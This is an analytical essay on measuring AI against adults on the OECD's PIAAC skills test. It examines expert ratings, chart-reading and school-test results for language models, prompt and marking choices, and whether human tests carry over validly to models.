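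The pattern of results by difficulty is also odd. The experts expected AI to do better on Level 2 questions (75%) than on the easiest ones (67%), where an adult at Level 2 would get 89%. This may reflect a real weakness, since some of the easiest questions use pictures, such as one that asks people to count bottles. But at least two thirds of the experts agreed on only two of the nine easiest questions. AI's overall score of 66% falls between the 52% expected of an adult at Level 2 and the 74% expected of one at Level 3. The OECD itself warned that the thin majorities may have produced arbitrary results.

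### The implausible fall in numeracy

Based on the experts' majority vote, AI's overall numeracy score fell from about 80% in 2016 to 66% in 2021. On the hardest questions, it fell by 35 percentage points. Computers had not become worse at arithmetic or reading tables in that time, and the OECD called the decline implausible.

The six people who took part in both studies show where it came from. The table gives their average numeracy ratings, leaving out "Maybe".

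| Expert | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ken Forbus | 51% | 98% |
| Jim Spohrer | 91% | 98% |
| Art Graesser | 21% | 59% |
| Ernest Davis | 19% | 48% |
| Jerry Hobbs | 98% | 95% |
| Vasile Rus | 70% | 2% |
| Average of the six | 58% | 67% |

Four of the six gave higher ratings in 2021, Hobbs's rating hardly changed, and Rus's fell from 70% to 2%, again because Rus assumed a more general system. When the six ratings are combined by majority vote, the result rises from 54% to 93% at Level 3 and from 20% to 60% at Level 4 and above. The average rose by only about eight points because Rus's reversal pulled it down, whereas one person's reversal can rarely change the result of a vote. If Rus had given the same rating as in 2016, the average would have reached 78%.

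The fall in the full panel's numeracy ratings therefore has a lot to do with who joined it. Of the five experts who gave very low numeracy ratings in 2021, only Rus had taken part in the 2016 pilot, while three of the four most positive experts, Forbus, Spohrer and Hobbs, had done so. The literacy ratings did not have this problem, partly by luck, because the new members included both the two lowest and the two highest raters, who roughly balanced each other.

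The OECD offered two further explanations for the fall: some experts had thought of a general system in 2021, and the experts of 2016 may have overestimated AI because there was so little research on problems like these. The OECD judged that AI's ability in numeracy had probably changed little over the period. The average rating from the six returning experts rose, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.65), and six people are a very small sample. The fall is best ignored, since it appears only when the panel changes, but the ratings don't establish whether AI had improved, or by how much.

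### What expert ratings can supply

In 2016 no single program could have attempted the PIAAC questions, so asking experts was the only way to get a measurement. Experts could assess every question, including kinds nobody was working on, and could explain what stood in the way. Some of these obstacles would not have been visible in a score. For instance, the experts thought a computer might have considerable trouble clicking on an answer even when it could work the answer out. They believed numeracy lagged behind because researchers and companies had seen little practical use in solving the questions, which were no harder for AI in principle.

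Ratings can also show where experts agree. Nearly all of them thought that AI could answer the easy literacy questions, and this was true however the OECD counted the votes. They placed AI at about Level 3 in literacy, which is reasonable evidence about narrow systems in 2021. In numeracy, the written comments and discussions were more informative than the scores, because experts who gave opposite ratings often agreed about what AI could do.

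The experts could not supply an error rate. An adult in the middle of Level 3 is expected to have a 68% chance of success on that level's questions, so the adult may get any of them wrong. The experts' 68% at the same level means that, of the 22 questions on which a majority agreed, the majority thought AI could answer about 15 and could not answer the other seven. This figure does not measure how often a system would make mistakes on those 15 questions, so a panel could produce the same 68% for a system that never does and for one that often does. The OECD compared the two figures directly, as if they were the same kind of quantity.

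No one could check the ratings at the time either, because they described what a team might have built with a year and $1 million, and no team built it. When two experts disagreed about the logbook, neither could point to a system as evidence. Adding more experts would have made the average rating more stable without showing whether it was correct. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who reviewed the OECD project's methods, discuss how many experts a reliable assessment needs, how to frame the tasks for them and how to combine their judgements. The numeracy study suggests that framing deserves the most attention. The OECD could have asked each expert for two ratings per question, one for a tool built for that question and one for a single system that had to take the whole test. Much of the disagreement would then have become two separate, useful results.

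To track progress, a panel would need the same members with the same idea of what they were rating. Rus's ratings show that even the same member may have a different idea five years later. Ratings also go out of date quickly. The experts in 2021 often had in mind GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and the four specialists gave their ratings about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

During the discussions, the experts sketched three ways to build a system for the numeracy test. An optimist suggested a program that would recognise the type of each question and pass it to a specialised tool. An expert with middling ratings proposed combining separate components for language, images, analogies and problem solving. Some of the pessimists favoured one model that would learn many kinds of task from text and images together, and gave low ratings because that approach was still at an early stage.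 Developers have since built widely used models much like the one the pessimists proposed. A researcher with access to the questions can now settle the experts' argument about the logbook without a vote, by giving all the questions to one such model and marking its answers.

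## What happens when the models take the tests themselves

Nobody appears to have published a study in which a language model answers PIAAC's questions, probably because outsiders can't get enough of them. The OECD's figures for AI on the test still come from the experts' ratings. In *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed benCHmarking of Large Language Models*, Fang, Oberski and Nguyen (2024) say that a fair comparison of models with people needs published questions, a clearly defined human population, and either people's answers or the statistics on each question. They knew of only two academic tests that met these conditions, and only for certain years: TIMSS, which tests schoolchildren in mathematics and science, and PIRLS, a reading test for nine- and ten-year-olds. PISA's organisers hold questions back so that they can measure trends, and PIAAC reuses its questions too.

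The nearest evidence therefore comes from other tests. PISA and TIMSS are for pupils of about 14 or 15. A chart-reading test for the general public and physics tests for undergraduates are closer to PIAAC's adult age group. The chart test is the most relevant of these, since many of PIAAC's numeracy questions use graphs and tables. But scores from none of these tests can be converted into PIAAC levels.

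### Turning a screen into a prompt

Adults answer PIAAC's questions on a tablet. A model receives a prompt, the text and images that the researcher sends it, and normally replies in words. The researcher has to adapt each question to this format, and can easily change its difficulty by doing so.

A model's score on chart questions can depend heavily on whether it gets the underlying data or only a picture. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the GPT-4 Multimodal Language Model on Visualization Literacy*, Bendeck and Stasko (2024) asked GPT-4 the same 629 questions about bar and line charts under both conditions. It answered 87% correctly with the data and 31% with only the image. GPT-4 could evidently compare and calculate, but it was poor at reading values off a picture. PIAAC's numeracy questions require people to get the information from the chart themselves, so the lower figure is the better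 guide to how GPT-4 would have done on them.

Giving a model screenshots of test questions comes closest to showing it what human test-takers see. Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, sent 3,662 images of physics questions, diagrams included, to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. In every subject category except laboratory skills, it outscored the average undergraduate who had taken the relevant course. It did worse on questions that required interpreting an image than on purely text questions. If the researchers had described the diagrams in words, GPT-4o might well have scored higher with the same ability in physics.

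Long documents cause a different problem. Part of the difficulty of PIAAC's recycling-cart question is choosing which web page to open. A researcher who pastes all six pages into one prompt removes that part of the task, so the question's difficulty rating of 270 points may no longer apply.

For questions that people answer by highlighting text, the researcher can ask the model to quote the sentence it would highlight. This probably makes little difference when the answer is a single sentence. Turning the question into multiple choice changes the test more, because blind guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. The researcher could also let the model operate the real screen, but then a misplaced click would count as a failure to read.

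The researcher must also decide which tools to allow. Kortemeyer and colleagues note that AI systems used to be bad at calculation. Newer ones write and run a short program instead. Allowing this amounts to giving the model a calculator, which seems reasonable on a test of everyday numeracy. Web access is harder to defend because the system might find the answers online.

### Attempts and marking

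A model may answer the same question differently each time, because the software usually chooses each next word partly at random. Bendeck and Stasko turned this randomness down as far as the settings allowed, but some variation remains, so they asked every question three times. On the chart-reading test, they gave credit only if all three answers were right.

Counting a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly three times in a row can lower its score a lot. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt. It has a 51% chance of being right all three times (0.8³) and a more than 99% chance of being right at least once. A researcher could accurately report any of these figures. An adult with a 67% chance on a question would fall to 30% under the three-in-a-row rule, but the adults in the human comparison group answered only once.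 The average over attempts is therefore the fairest figure for comparing models with people. The three-in-a-row figure is more useful to an employer who wants to know whether the system can be trusted with the same job every day.

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but a person or a model has to judge open answers. Fang and colleagues marked theirs by hand with the official TIMSS guide, which allows partial credit on some questions. Kortemeyer and colleagues ignored the partial-credit rules of two of their tests, and say that this understates the model's performance on one of them. Other researchers use a second model to mark answers, which saves time but adds that model's mistakes to the result. PIAAC would be easier to mark than most tests because it doesn't require anyone to write a sentence.

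### Reading charts

The Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT), designed for people without special training, has 53 multiple-choice questions about 12 kinds of chart. The average person in the original study got about 35 questions right. The official score deducts points for wrong answers to discourage guessing, and on that scale the human mean is 28.82, with a standard deviation of 8.16.

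GPT-4 scored 19.67 when Bendeck and Stasko gave it the test in early 2024, around the 16th percentile of people. It couldn't read the height of Japan's bar in a bar chart, which people find easy, but it correctly counted the bars shorter than Thailand's on the same chart, which people find harder. It correctly answered three of the 13 questions that asked for a value.

A year later, Das, Tarun and Mueller (2025), in *Charts-of-Thought*, showed how much the researcher's instructions can affect a model's score. They redrew the charts with new data, so that models couldn't rely on remembered answers, and tested three newer models with two prompts. The short prompt asked for the best answer based only on the chart. The long one told the model to copy the chart's values into a table, sort them, and check them against the picture before answering. The table gives the official VLAT scores.

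| Test-taker | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 23.50 | 35.67 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro (Google) | 37.72 | 42.78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 39.89 | 49.44 |
| Average person, original charts | 28.82 | – |

On the same questions, GPT-4.5 scored below the average person with the short prompt and well above with the long one. If people's scores follow a bell curve, it moved from about the 26th percentile to about the 80th.

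In one question, test-takers had to say in how many months coffee beans had been cheaper than in December 2014, choosing from 3, 5, 9 or 12. The right answer was 12. With the short prompt, GPT-4.5 answered 5 and the other two models answered 9. With the long prompt, the other two got it right and GPT-4.5 answered 11, which wasn't an option and which a person ticking boxes couldn't have chosen. A lenient marker might have counted 11 as 12, the nearest option, but a strict one would have marked it wrong.

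Das and colleagues defend the long prompt by arguing that people also read charts in steps, extracting values before they compare them. That is a fair reason to try it, but the prompt also contains coaching. For example, it includes an instruction to mark every value even slightly below the reference value in a "less than" comparison, which is almost exactly what the coffee question requires. The people whose scores make up the human average had no such advice. Because the long prompt shows what the model can do with help, the short prompt is better for comparing the model with them.

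Claude 3.7 Sonnet, again with the long prompt, scored 50.17 on the original charts, far above GPT-4's 19.67. Some of the gap may come from the scoring. Das and colleagues describe the same rule of three correct answers out of three, but several of their counts of correct answers, such as 34.67 out of 53, aren't whole numbers. These counts look like averages over the three runs, which would be a more lenient method. With the long prompt, the GPT-4 model from the earlier study scored 24.89, which is below the average person's score. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from better models.

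Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report the most recent results in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*. They again made new charts and questions. They put each of the 53 questions to each model 120 times, varying the order of the options, and told the model to reply with a letter and to guess if unsure. They then repeated the test twice with fewer attempts, first adding a sample question with its chart and answer to the prompt, and then also explaining the solution.

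| Model | Letter only | Sample question added | Explained sample added | Right on every attempt (letter only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.9% | 57.3% | 56.8% | 29 of 53 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 91.1% | 93.6% | 93.6% | 41 of 53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.7% | 95.2% | 91.9% | 34 of 53 |

With the plain prompt, all three models beat the human average of about 66% on the original questions. Adding a sample question helped the other two models slightly but took Claude Opus 4.5 below the human average. On the question that asked for a value from a line chart, Claude was right in all 120 attempts without the sample, so it could clearly read the chart, but it was wrong every time with the sample. Seto and colleagues had already found that two or more samples made the models' outputs inconsistent, and they suggest that additional pairs of images and text may add noise. A researcher who used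 only the prompt with the sample would have concluded that Claude reads charts worse than most people.

The last column shows again how much the scoring rule matters. Gemini 3 Flash has the highest average with the plain prompt, but GPT-5.2 Pro has seven more questions with no wrong answers. If a question counted only when all 120 answers were correct, GPT-5.2 Pro would lead with 77%, and Gemini would have 64%, just under the average person's score on one attempt.

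There are two reasons to be cautious about the comparison with people. First, the people and the models answered different questions. New charts are a sensible precaution against leaked answers, but nobody has checked that the new questions are exactly as hard for people as the old ones. Second, a model may answer partly from general knowledge instead of from the chart. *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (2026) warns that tests designed for people can't separate the two. Invented data make it harder to answer from general knowledge, at least when the numbers differ from real ones.

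The models were also much weaker at judging whether a chart was misleading. Seto and colleagues showed them misleading charts, along with corrected versions of some, and asked them to list any misleading elements. All three did poorly, though Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest VLAT score, did best. PIAAC's definition of numeracy includes reasoning critically about mathematical content, so a high VLAT score reflects only part of what PIAAC tests.

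### School tests in reading, mathematics and science

The OECD ran its own direct test in 2023, giving PISA questions to the two models then behind ChatGPT. The OECD's *Putting AI to the test* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 solved 35% of a set of mathematics tasks and GPT-4 solved 40%, while 15-year-olds averaged 51%. According to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*, GPT-3.5 solved 73% of the reading questions and 66% of the science questions, and GPT-4 solved 85% and 84%. Both models beat the average student in reading and science.

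AI's scores rose by 18 points in science, 12 in reading and only five in mathematics, although the OECD wrote that AI was quickly catching up with students in mathematics. Diagrams may have lowered the mathematics scores. GPT-3.5 accepted only text, so testers had to describe a figure in words or leave the question out.

The trial also allowed a small check on expert judgement. In 2022, experts had rated how confident they were that AI could solve 16 of the science questions. GPT-3.5 solved 12 of them. If average confidence above 50% counts as a prediction that AI would succeed, the experts were right about 13 of the 16. This gives some support to the science ratings, but not to the ratings for PIAAC numeracy, where the experts disagreed far more.

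Fang and colleagues placed two models on the same ability scale as eighth-grade pupils, rather than reporting only percentages. A PIAAC study would have to do the same. They used the 88 published eighth-grade mathematics questions from the 2011 round of TIMSS, which typically tested about 4,000 pupils in each of 56 countries and regions. The models were GPT-4 with Vision, a version that accepts images, and Google's Gemini Pro Vision. The researchers prompted them to reason step by step, using 11 slightly different versions of the instructions because small changes in wording can alter a model's answers.

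TIMSS publishes the slope and difficulty of each question, estimated from pupils' answers. The researchers kept these values fixed and looked for the ability that made each model's answers most probable. For open questions marked right or wrong, the formula is essentially the one PIAAC uses. For multiple-choice questions it has an extra term, c, for guessing:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−1.7a(θ − b)))

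The 1.7 is only a scaling constant. The term c is the chance that someone with very little ability picks the right option. If c is 0.25 and the test-taker's ability equals the question's difficulty, P is 0.25 + 0.75/2, or about 63%, instead of the 50% it would be if c were 0. A weak test-taker's correct answer to a hard multiple-choice question may be luck, so it raises the estimated ability less than a correct answer to an equally hard open question.

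GPT-4 with Vision came first by either method, ahead of the average pupil in every country. When the researchers counted percentages, its lead over second-placed South Korea was statistically clear. On the ability scale, the margins of error overlapped, so GPT-4 wasn't clearly better than the average South Korean pupil, and a good many South Korean 14-year-olds must have been better than GPT-4. The method also changed other places in the ranking, with Hungary, for example, dropping from 11th to 16th.

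Even the wider margin of error may be too narrow. The researchers combined the results of the 11 versions with a formula that normally assumes independent measurements, but all 11 used the same 88 questions. Rewording the instructions shows how sensitive a model is to wording, but not how it would do on other mathematics questions.

This approach also assumes that the questions pupils find hard are hard for models too. The match seems to depend on the subject. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) compared 18 models with human test-takers in three subjects and found that the models resembled people most in reading.

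A later study, *PISA-BENCH* (Haller, Barth and colleagues, 2025), collected 122 PISA questions from 2012 and earlier, all with images, and translated them into five more languages. GPT-4o rephrased questions where necessary and wrote any missing answer options, and human annotators checked the results. The models then wrote free answers, which another OpenAI model marked against the official solutions. The models' scores can't be compared exactly with those of the 2012 students, who never saw the reworded questions.

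GPT-4o scored 71.0% in English, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 69.4%. With only 122 questions, each figure has a standard error of about four points, so the gap is too small to show which model is better. GPT-4o had also helped to prepare the test, which complicates the comparison.

Scores varied by language and by type of question. Qwen's score fell from 69.4% in English to 58.2% in German, and GPT-4o averaged about four points less in the other languages than in English. Some of this may be due to imperfect translations and to the text inside the images, which stayed in English. Questions about space and geometry, such as working out what a pile of dice looks like from above, were the hardest, with error rates between 50% and 79% depending on the language.

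### Problem solving needs an agent

A single prompt can't properly test PIAAC's third domain, adaptive problem solving. According to the OECD's *Adult problem solving skills*, people have to adapt to changes, choose among physical, social and digital resources, and keep track of their own progress. In the driving task, the obstacles appear only after the respondent has made a plan. If a researcher put the whole task in one prompt, the model could plan around the obstacles from the start and would never have to give up a plan that had been working.

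To keep the task intact, the researcher has to turn the model into an agent, a system that acts on its surroundings over many steps. Software sends the model a screenshot, and the model returns an action, such as a click at a specific point. The software carries out the action and sends a new screenshot, repeating the cycle until the model signals that it has finished.

The researcher also has to limit the number of steps the agent can take. A generous limit seems fair, since PIAAC has no time limit for people. The researcher might also give the agent the code behind the page, which names every button and makes clicking much easier. That would be reasonable in a test of planning, but it would spoil a test of whether the agent could use the same screen as a person. Marking only the final route would miss part of what the OECD wants to measure, because an agent can find a good route by trying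 everything, without noticing that its first plan had failed.

None of the chart or school results above measures adaptive problem solving. Developers do test agents on benchmarks of office and web tasks, but those scores can't be converted to PIAAC's scale because representative samples of adults haven't done the same tasks. The experts' 2016 ratings covered only the older version of the domain. There seems to be no expert rating or direct result for AI on the current version, so any claim about AI's PIAAC level in this domain is a guess.

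### Where current models stand

Charts are the best-documented area. Seto and colleagues tested three models on ordinary chart questions, and two of them were right more than 90% of the time, compared with about 66% for the average person. Two years earlier, GPT-4 had done worse than most people. Newer models have appeared since the study. The remaining weaknesses are in particular tasks. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the correct range of values in a bar chart in only 5% of its attempts, while 54% of people answered correctly.

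GPT-4's score of 40% on PISA mathematics is far out of date. Current models can do much harder mathematics than anything in PIAAC, so the calculations in its numeracy questions should be easy for them. Any mistakes would more likely come from the pictures, such as the photographs of objects to count in the easiest questions. The models in Haller and colleagues' study did worst on spatial questions, but that study is from 2025 and includes none of today's leading models. A current model might therefore miss some questions that nearly every adult gets right while answering all the hard ones correctly.

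Reading has the least recent evidence, perhaps because few researchers still see it as an open question. GPT-4 answered 85% of the PISA reading questions correctly in 2023, and by June 2025 the OECD was treating it as common knowledge that ChatGPT could outperform most students on tests like PISA. Given the progress since then, a leading model would probably get nearly all of PIAAC's literacy questions right if it received them as text. That is an inference from a test for 15-year-olds, but the OECD could check it fairly easily, since it owns the questions and already has the adults' results. The most useful test would give each model the original screens with only the instructions that adults receive, and report the average over several attempts.

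## Whether the same score means the same ability in people and machines

If an adult answered two thirds of the numeracy questions correctly, we could guess fairly well which ones they had missed, because people with similar scores mostly miss the harder ones. We would also expect them to do about as well on a new set of questions. If the OECD gave a model the original screens and it got the same score, we couldn't safely assume either. The model might, for example, miss questions that hardly any adult gets wrong.

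### Skills a human test takes for granted

One easy PIAAC question shows a picture of packaged bottles and asks people to count them. Nearly every adult can recognise a partly hidden bottle, but the experts in the 2016 pilot gave AI their lowest rating on this question. The OECD later explained that the packaging made many of the bottles unrecognisable to the software of the time, and that the experts had no doubts about the numerical reasoning.

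Statisticians could not have learned from the survey's data that the question depends on recognising the bottles, because they infer what a question measures from differences between people. If low-scoring and high-scoring adults all recognise the bottles, recognition does not explain any of the differences in their scores. A test can therefore depend on a skill that its designers never measured and had no reason to think about.

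Test designers also take into account what people find tedious or difficult. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's AIME score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which language models have often got wrong. PIAAC's harder reading questions, by contrast, are hard partly because the texts are long and contain distracting passages, and length may be much less of an obstacle for a model than for a tired adult.

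The OECD looked for a way to separate these hidden requirements from literacy and numeracy. Some experts suggested listing the capabilities each question needs and rating AI on each one. The OECD decided against this because the experts would have had to agree on the list first. Instead, it asked them to note which parts of a question AI could do when it could not answer the whole question.

Bean and colleagues recommend testing the extra skill separately and accounting for it in the score. For the bottle question, a researcher could give the model the same problem in words, then ask it to identify objects in similar photographs. If it fails only with the photographs, its arithmetic is fine. Whether its numeracy score should then go up is less clear, because PIAAC deliberately tests whether people can get numbers out of pictures, charts and tables. The lower score is the relevant one for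 a company that wants to use the model to count warehouse stock from photographs.

### The argument against human tests

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, don't think adjustments like these are enough. They want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and to develop tests for AI instead. They compare the current practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean what it means for a person.

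Their argument starts with how tests are built. Nobody can observe numeracy or open-mindedness directly, so designers write questions that should depend on the trait, give them to a sample of the people the test is for, and estimate from the answers how strongly each question depends on it. They then revise the questions and try again. The finished test consists of the questions and, for each one, numbers estimated from that population.

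PIAAC's curves describe residents of the participating countries aged 16 to 65. A question that is hard for them may not be hard for a language model, and it may not separate good models from bad ones as sharply as it separates good readers from bad ones. Sühr and colleagues add that the trait itself may not carry over, because psychologists derived it from the behaviour of people, who have bodies and social lives. The OECD's definition of literacy has some of this problem because it includes achieving one's goals and taking part in society, and it isn't obvious what that would mean for a model.

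Sühr and colleagues conclude that a score on a human test does not mean the same thing for a model as for a person until someone has validated the test for models. That seems right, but it shows only that evidence is missing. A test can work outside the population it was made for. For example, the designers of the OECD's online skills test validated it only up to the age of 65, yet few people would call a 70-year-old's result meaningless. A language model differs from the original sample far more than a 70-year-old does, so the test needs much more checking before it is used on models. Researchers would have reason to give up human tests altogether only if those checks failed.

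The checks concern construct validity. Sühr and colleagues use a strict definition from the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues, under which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Showing this can take a long time. Psychologists proposed in 1974 that people have a working memory as well as a short-term memory, and it took decades of experiments to establish that the two are distinct but connected.

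Researchers gather evidence of a test's construct validity by checking whether the questions cover the whole ability, whether scores agree more with other tests of the same ability than with tests of something else, and whether they predict what people do outside the test. Developers of AI benchmarks often skip this work. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About a third included a human baseline. PIAAC, which has a published framework and has tested a quarter of a million adults, is far better documented than most of the tests that AI companies quote, but its documentation is about people.

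### Measurement invariance

Part of what Sühr and colleagues ask for has an exact definition. A test has measurement invariance if test-takers of equal ability have the same chances of each answer, whichever group they belong to. They use the version that William Meredith published in 1993:

F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ)

X is the answer to a question, θ is the ability or trait, and g is the group. F gives the chances of the possible answers, and the upright line means "given". The rule is that once we know a test-taker's ability, knowing their group doesn't help us predict their answers. On PIAAC, a machine and an adult who both have an ability of 250 should have the same 67% chance of correctly answering a question at 250 points, and equal chances on every other question. The bottle question broke this rule in 2016, because a program could have been excellent at arithmetic and still have had almost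 no chance of getting it right.

To test for invariance, researchers often use a factor model, which describes each answer as a sum:

X = α + λθ + ε

Here θ is zero for a person with an average amount of the trait, so α is that person's expected answer. The loading, λ, is how much the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit, and ε is everything else that affects the answer. The loading corresponds roughly to the slope of a PIAAC question, and α is related to the question's difficulty. Researchers estimate these numbers separately for each group and compare them. Sometimes the loadings match but the values of α do not, which means that answers depend on the trait equally in both groups, but some questions are easier for one group for another reason. Researchers could still use such a test to rank machines against each other, but not to rank them fairly against people.

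Sühr and colleagues give an example from a personality questionnaire, in which people rate how much they agree that they are someone who "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". The statement is supposed to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on that trait was 0.60. The square of a standardized loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, so open-mindedness explained 36%. When Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the questionnaire a hundred times, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variation, and the statement depended almost as much on neuroticism (0.24). They conclude that it can't be used to measure GPT-4's personality.

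A reader might fairly put little weight on the size of that gap, because a hundred runs of GPT-4 are more like one person taking the test a hundred times than a hundred people taking it once.

The runs differ only by chance. If GPT-4's level of open-mindedness were perfectly stable, it would be the same in every run and could not explain any variation in the answers. A low loading was therefore likely whether or not the questionnaire works for models. Sühr and colleagues had to leave out 18 of the 60 statements because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way every time. They admit that treating one model as a population is disputable, and report that other ways of creating variation, such as telling the model to play different characters, didn't produce invariance either.

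The alternative is to test many different models, but then someone has to decide what a representative sample of models is. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them variants of the same few. PIAAC can draw a random sample of a country's residents, but there is no comparable register of models to sample from.

### Looking for the machine's level

PIAAC's questions have right answers, which allows a simpler check that works on a single machine. If the machine's answers follow the human curve, its results on easy, medium and hard questions should all give the same estimate of its ability. If the estimates differ, no proficiency level describes the machine properly.

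The only AI results on PIAAC broken down by difficulty are the experts' ratings, which can show how the check works but not how a real model behaves. The table compares these ratings with two hypothetical adults, one for literacy and one for numeracy. Each adult's score is set so that the human curve predicts the same number of correct answers as the experts predicted for AI, which is 43 of 54 in literacy and 35 of 53 in numeracy. The curve has a slope of 0.035, and each group of questions is placed in the middle of its difficulty level.

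| Difficulty of questions | Literacy: experts on AI | Literacy: adult at 320 | Numeracy: experts on AI | Numeracy: adult at 276 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 100% | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| Level 2 | 93% | 96% | 75% | 83% |
| Level 3 | 68% | 80% | 63% | 47% |
| Level 4 and above | 70% | 42% | 40% | 13% |

In literacy, the two columns agree on the easier questions but differ on the harder ones. The 68% on Level 3 questions (15 of 22) is what an adult at about 301, in the middle of Level 3, would get, but that adult would have less than one chance in a hundred of answering seven of the ten hardest questions. The 70% on those hardest questions is what an adult at about 354, in the middle of Level 4, would get, but that adult would hardly ever do as badly as 15 out of 22 on the Level 3 questions. An adult at 320 would be expected to score above 68% on the Level 3 questions and below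 70% on the hardest ones. Still, there are so few questions that a real person at 320 would produce a pattern this uneven perhaps one time in eight, so the literacy ratings don't rule out a human-like pattern.

The numeracy ratings fit much worse. The matching adult score climbs with the difficulty of the questions, from 200 on the easiest to 261, 295 and finally 318. So the same AI would be at Level 1, Level 2 or Level 3, depending on which questions one looked at. An adult at 276 would miss three or more of the nine easiest questions less than once in 300 attempts. (The curve for numeracy is slightly flatter than the one used here, but this changes the scores by less than ten points.)

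The misfit in numeracy may come from the experts' judgments rather than from a difference in how numeracy is organised in AI and in people. The experts' majorities were about as thin as coin tosses would produce, and coin tosses would also give a flat line, with AI passing about half of the questions at every level. The bottle question suggests that some of the misfit was real, but determining how much would require a model's actual answers.

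Real answers from other tests do show mismatches of this kind. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 had trouble with a bar chart that more than half of people read correctly. Results from Säuberli and colleagues suggest that the match may be better in reading. The check also can't detect a difference when a model gets everything right, because its answers then fit the curve of a very able adult perfectly, however it arrived at them.

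### Do human tests transfer to models?

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison of people and models, gave 54 downloadable models text versions of 13 tasks from human psychology experiments and compared their answers with data from the original studies. The models often showed the same effects as people but made quite different errors.

In one task, the test-taker repeats a list of digits in order or backwards. Both people and models do worse backwards. But the models repeated nine digits in order 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people. They reversed three digits only 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people. The digits stayed visible to the models, whereas people had to remember them. So the long lists tested memory in people and something closer to copying in models, and a total score combining the forward and backward lists would have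 hidden the difference.

The Stroop task, which requires naming a colour while ignoring a colour word, gave a similar result. When the word and the colour conflicted, people's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%, and the models' fell from 93% to 56%. This gap was much smaller, and possibly absent, among the nine largest models. In another task, which asks whether the current letter matches the one two places back, the largest models still raised far more false alarms than people.

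These results may not hold for today's leading models. Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, and 51 of the 54 models they did test had to answer without reasoning first. No one gave the text versions to people, so some of the differences between people and models may come from turning the tasks into text. The results support the claim that a shared effect can hide different errors more strongly than the claim that machines in general make these particular errors.

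Machine abilities may not divide up the way human ones do. When people who do well on one test of working memory also do well on others, psychologists take this as evidence that the tests measure a shared ability. Hou and colleagues checked whether the usual groups of tasks, such as working memory and cognitive control, helped predict the scores of model families left out of the analysis. The groups helped very little, and about 15% of all possible groupings of the same sizes did at least as well. The best single predictor of a model's performance across the tasks was closely related to its size.

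Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found much the same in ordinary benchmark scores. When researchers apply the statistics of human intelligence testing to these scores, the "ability" they extract is often little more than the model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it), which has no counterpart in people. A correlation between models' literacy and numeracy scores is therefore weak evidence that either test measures what its name suggests, because bigger models may be better at nearly everything. Kearns still kept the human methods, and found that a statistical model that allowed for both size and measurement error predicted scores on new benchmarks better than one based on size-related trends alone.

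The most discouraging results come from questionnaires about attitudes and personality. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values, then compared the scores with the models' behaviour. The sexism task was to write reference letters for men and women, and the racism task was to advise Black and white users on where to live. The test scores correlated with each other roughly as they do in people, but they did not predict behaviour. For sexism and racism the correlation with behaviour was negative, so models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to behave in a more prejudiced way. With 17 models, a weak correlation in either direction could be chance, but there was no sign of the positive correlation that would make the tests useful.

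*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes similar problems in earlier studies. Some models agreed with both a statement about their personality and its opposite, even though the questionnaire's score on a standard measure of internal consistency was still good. Models also gave increasingly socially desirable answers as a questionnaire went on, and this shift was larger in more capable models.

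I think most test designers would say this matters less for a test like PIAAC than it may seem, because PIAAC requires a model to perform tasks rather than describe itself, as it would in a questionnaire.

A tendency to agree with statements won't help a model calculate a mileage claim correctly. Answering a PIAAC question is a small sample of the behaviour the test measures, whereas answering "are you inventive?" only reports on that behaviour. The failures of personality tests are a good reason to check ability tests too, but they don't show that ability tests fail.

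### Reading a score as a record of tasks

One reply to Sühr and colleagues is to compare only performance on the test questions. If a model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly and the average adult answers 50%, the model did better on those questions, however each reached its answers. This claim doesn't require a factor model or a trait shared by people and machines. Sühr and colleagues accept much of this argument, agreeing that comparing models with people on human tests can be informative and that benchmarks have helped the field by ranking models reliably.

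Even the modest reading assumes that the result on the 57 literacy questions would hold for similar questions. Sühr and colleagues cite an image-recognition experiment in which Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two benchmarks. The models kept their ranking, but their accuracy changed a good deal. Rankings also tend to be stable only among models trained on the same data, and people and language models have not had the same training. A model's lead of a few points over adults might therefore disappear on a new set of questions, though a lead of forty points is safer if the model had not already seen the questions. The best protection is to write new questions and give them to adults as well as models, which the chart-reading studies did not do.

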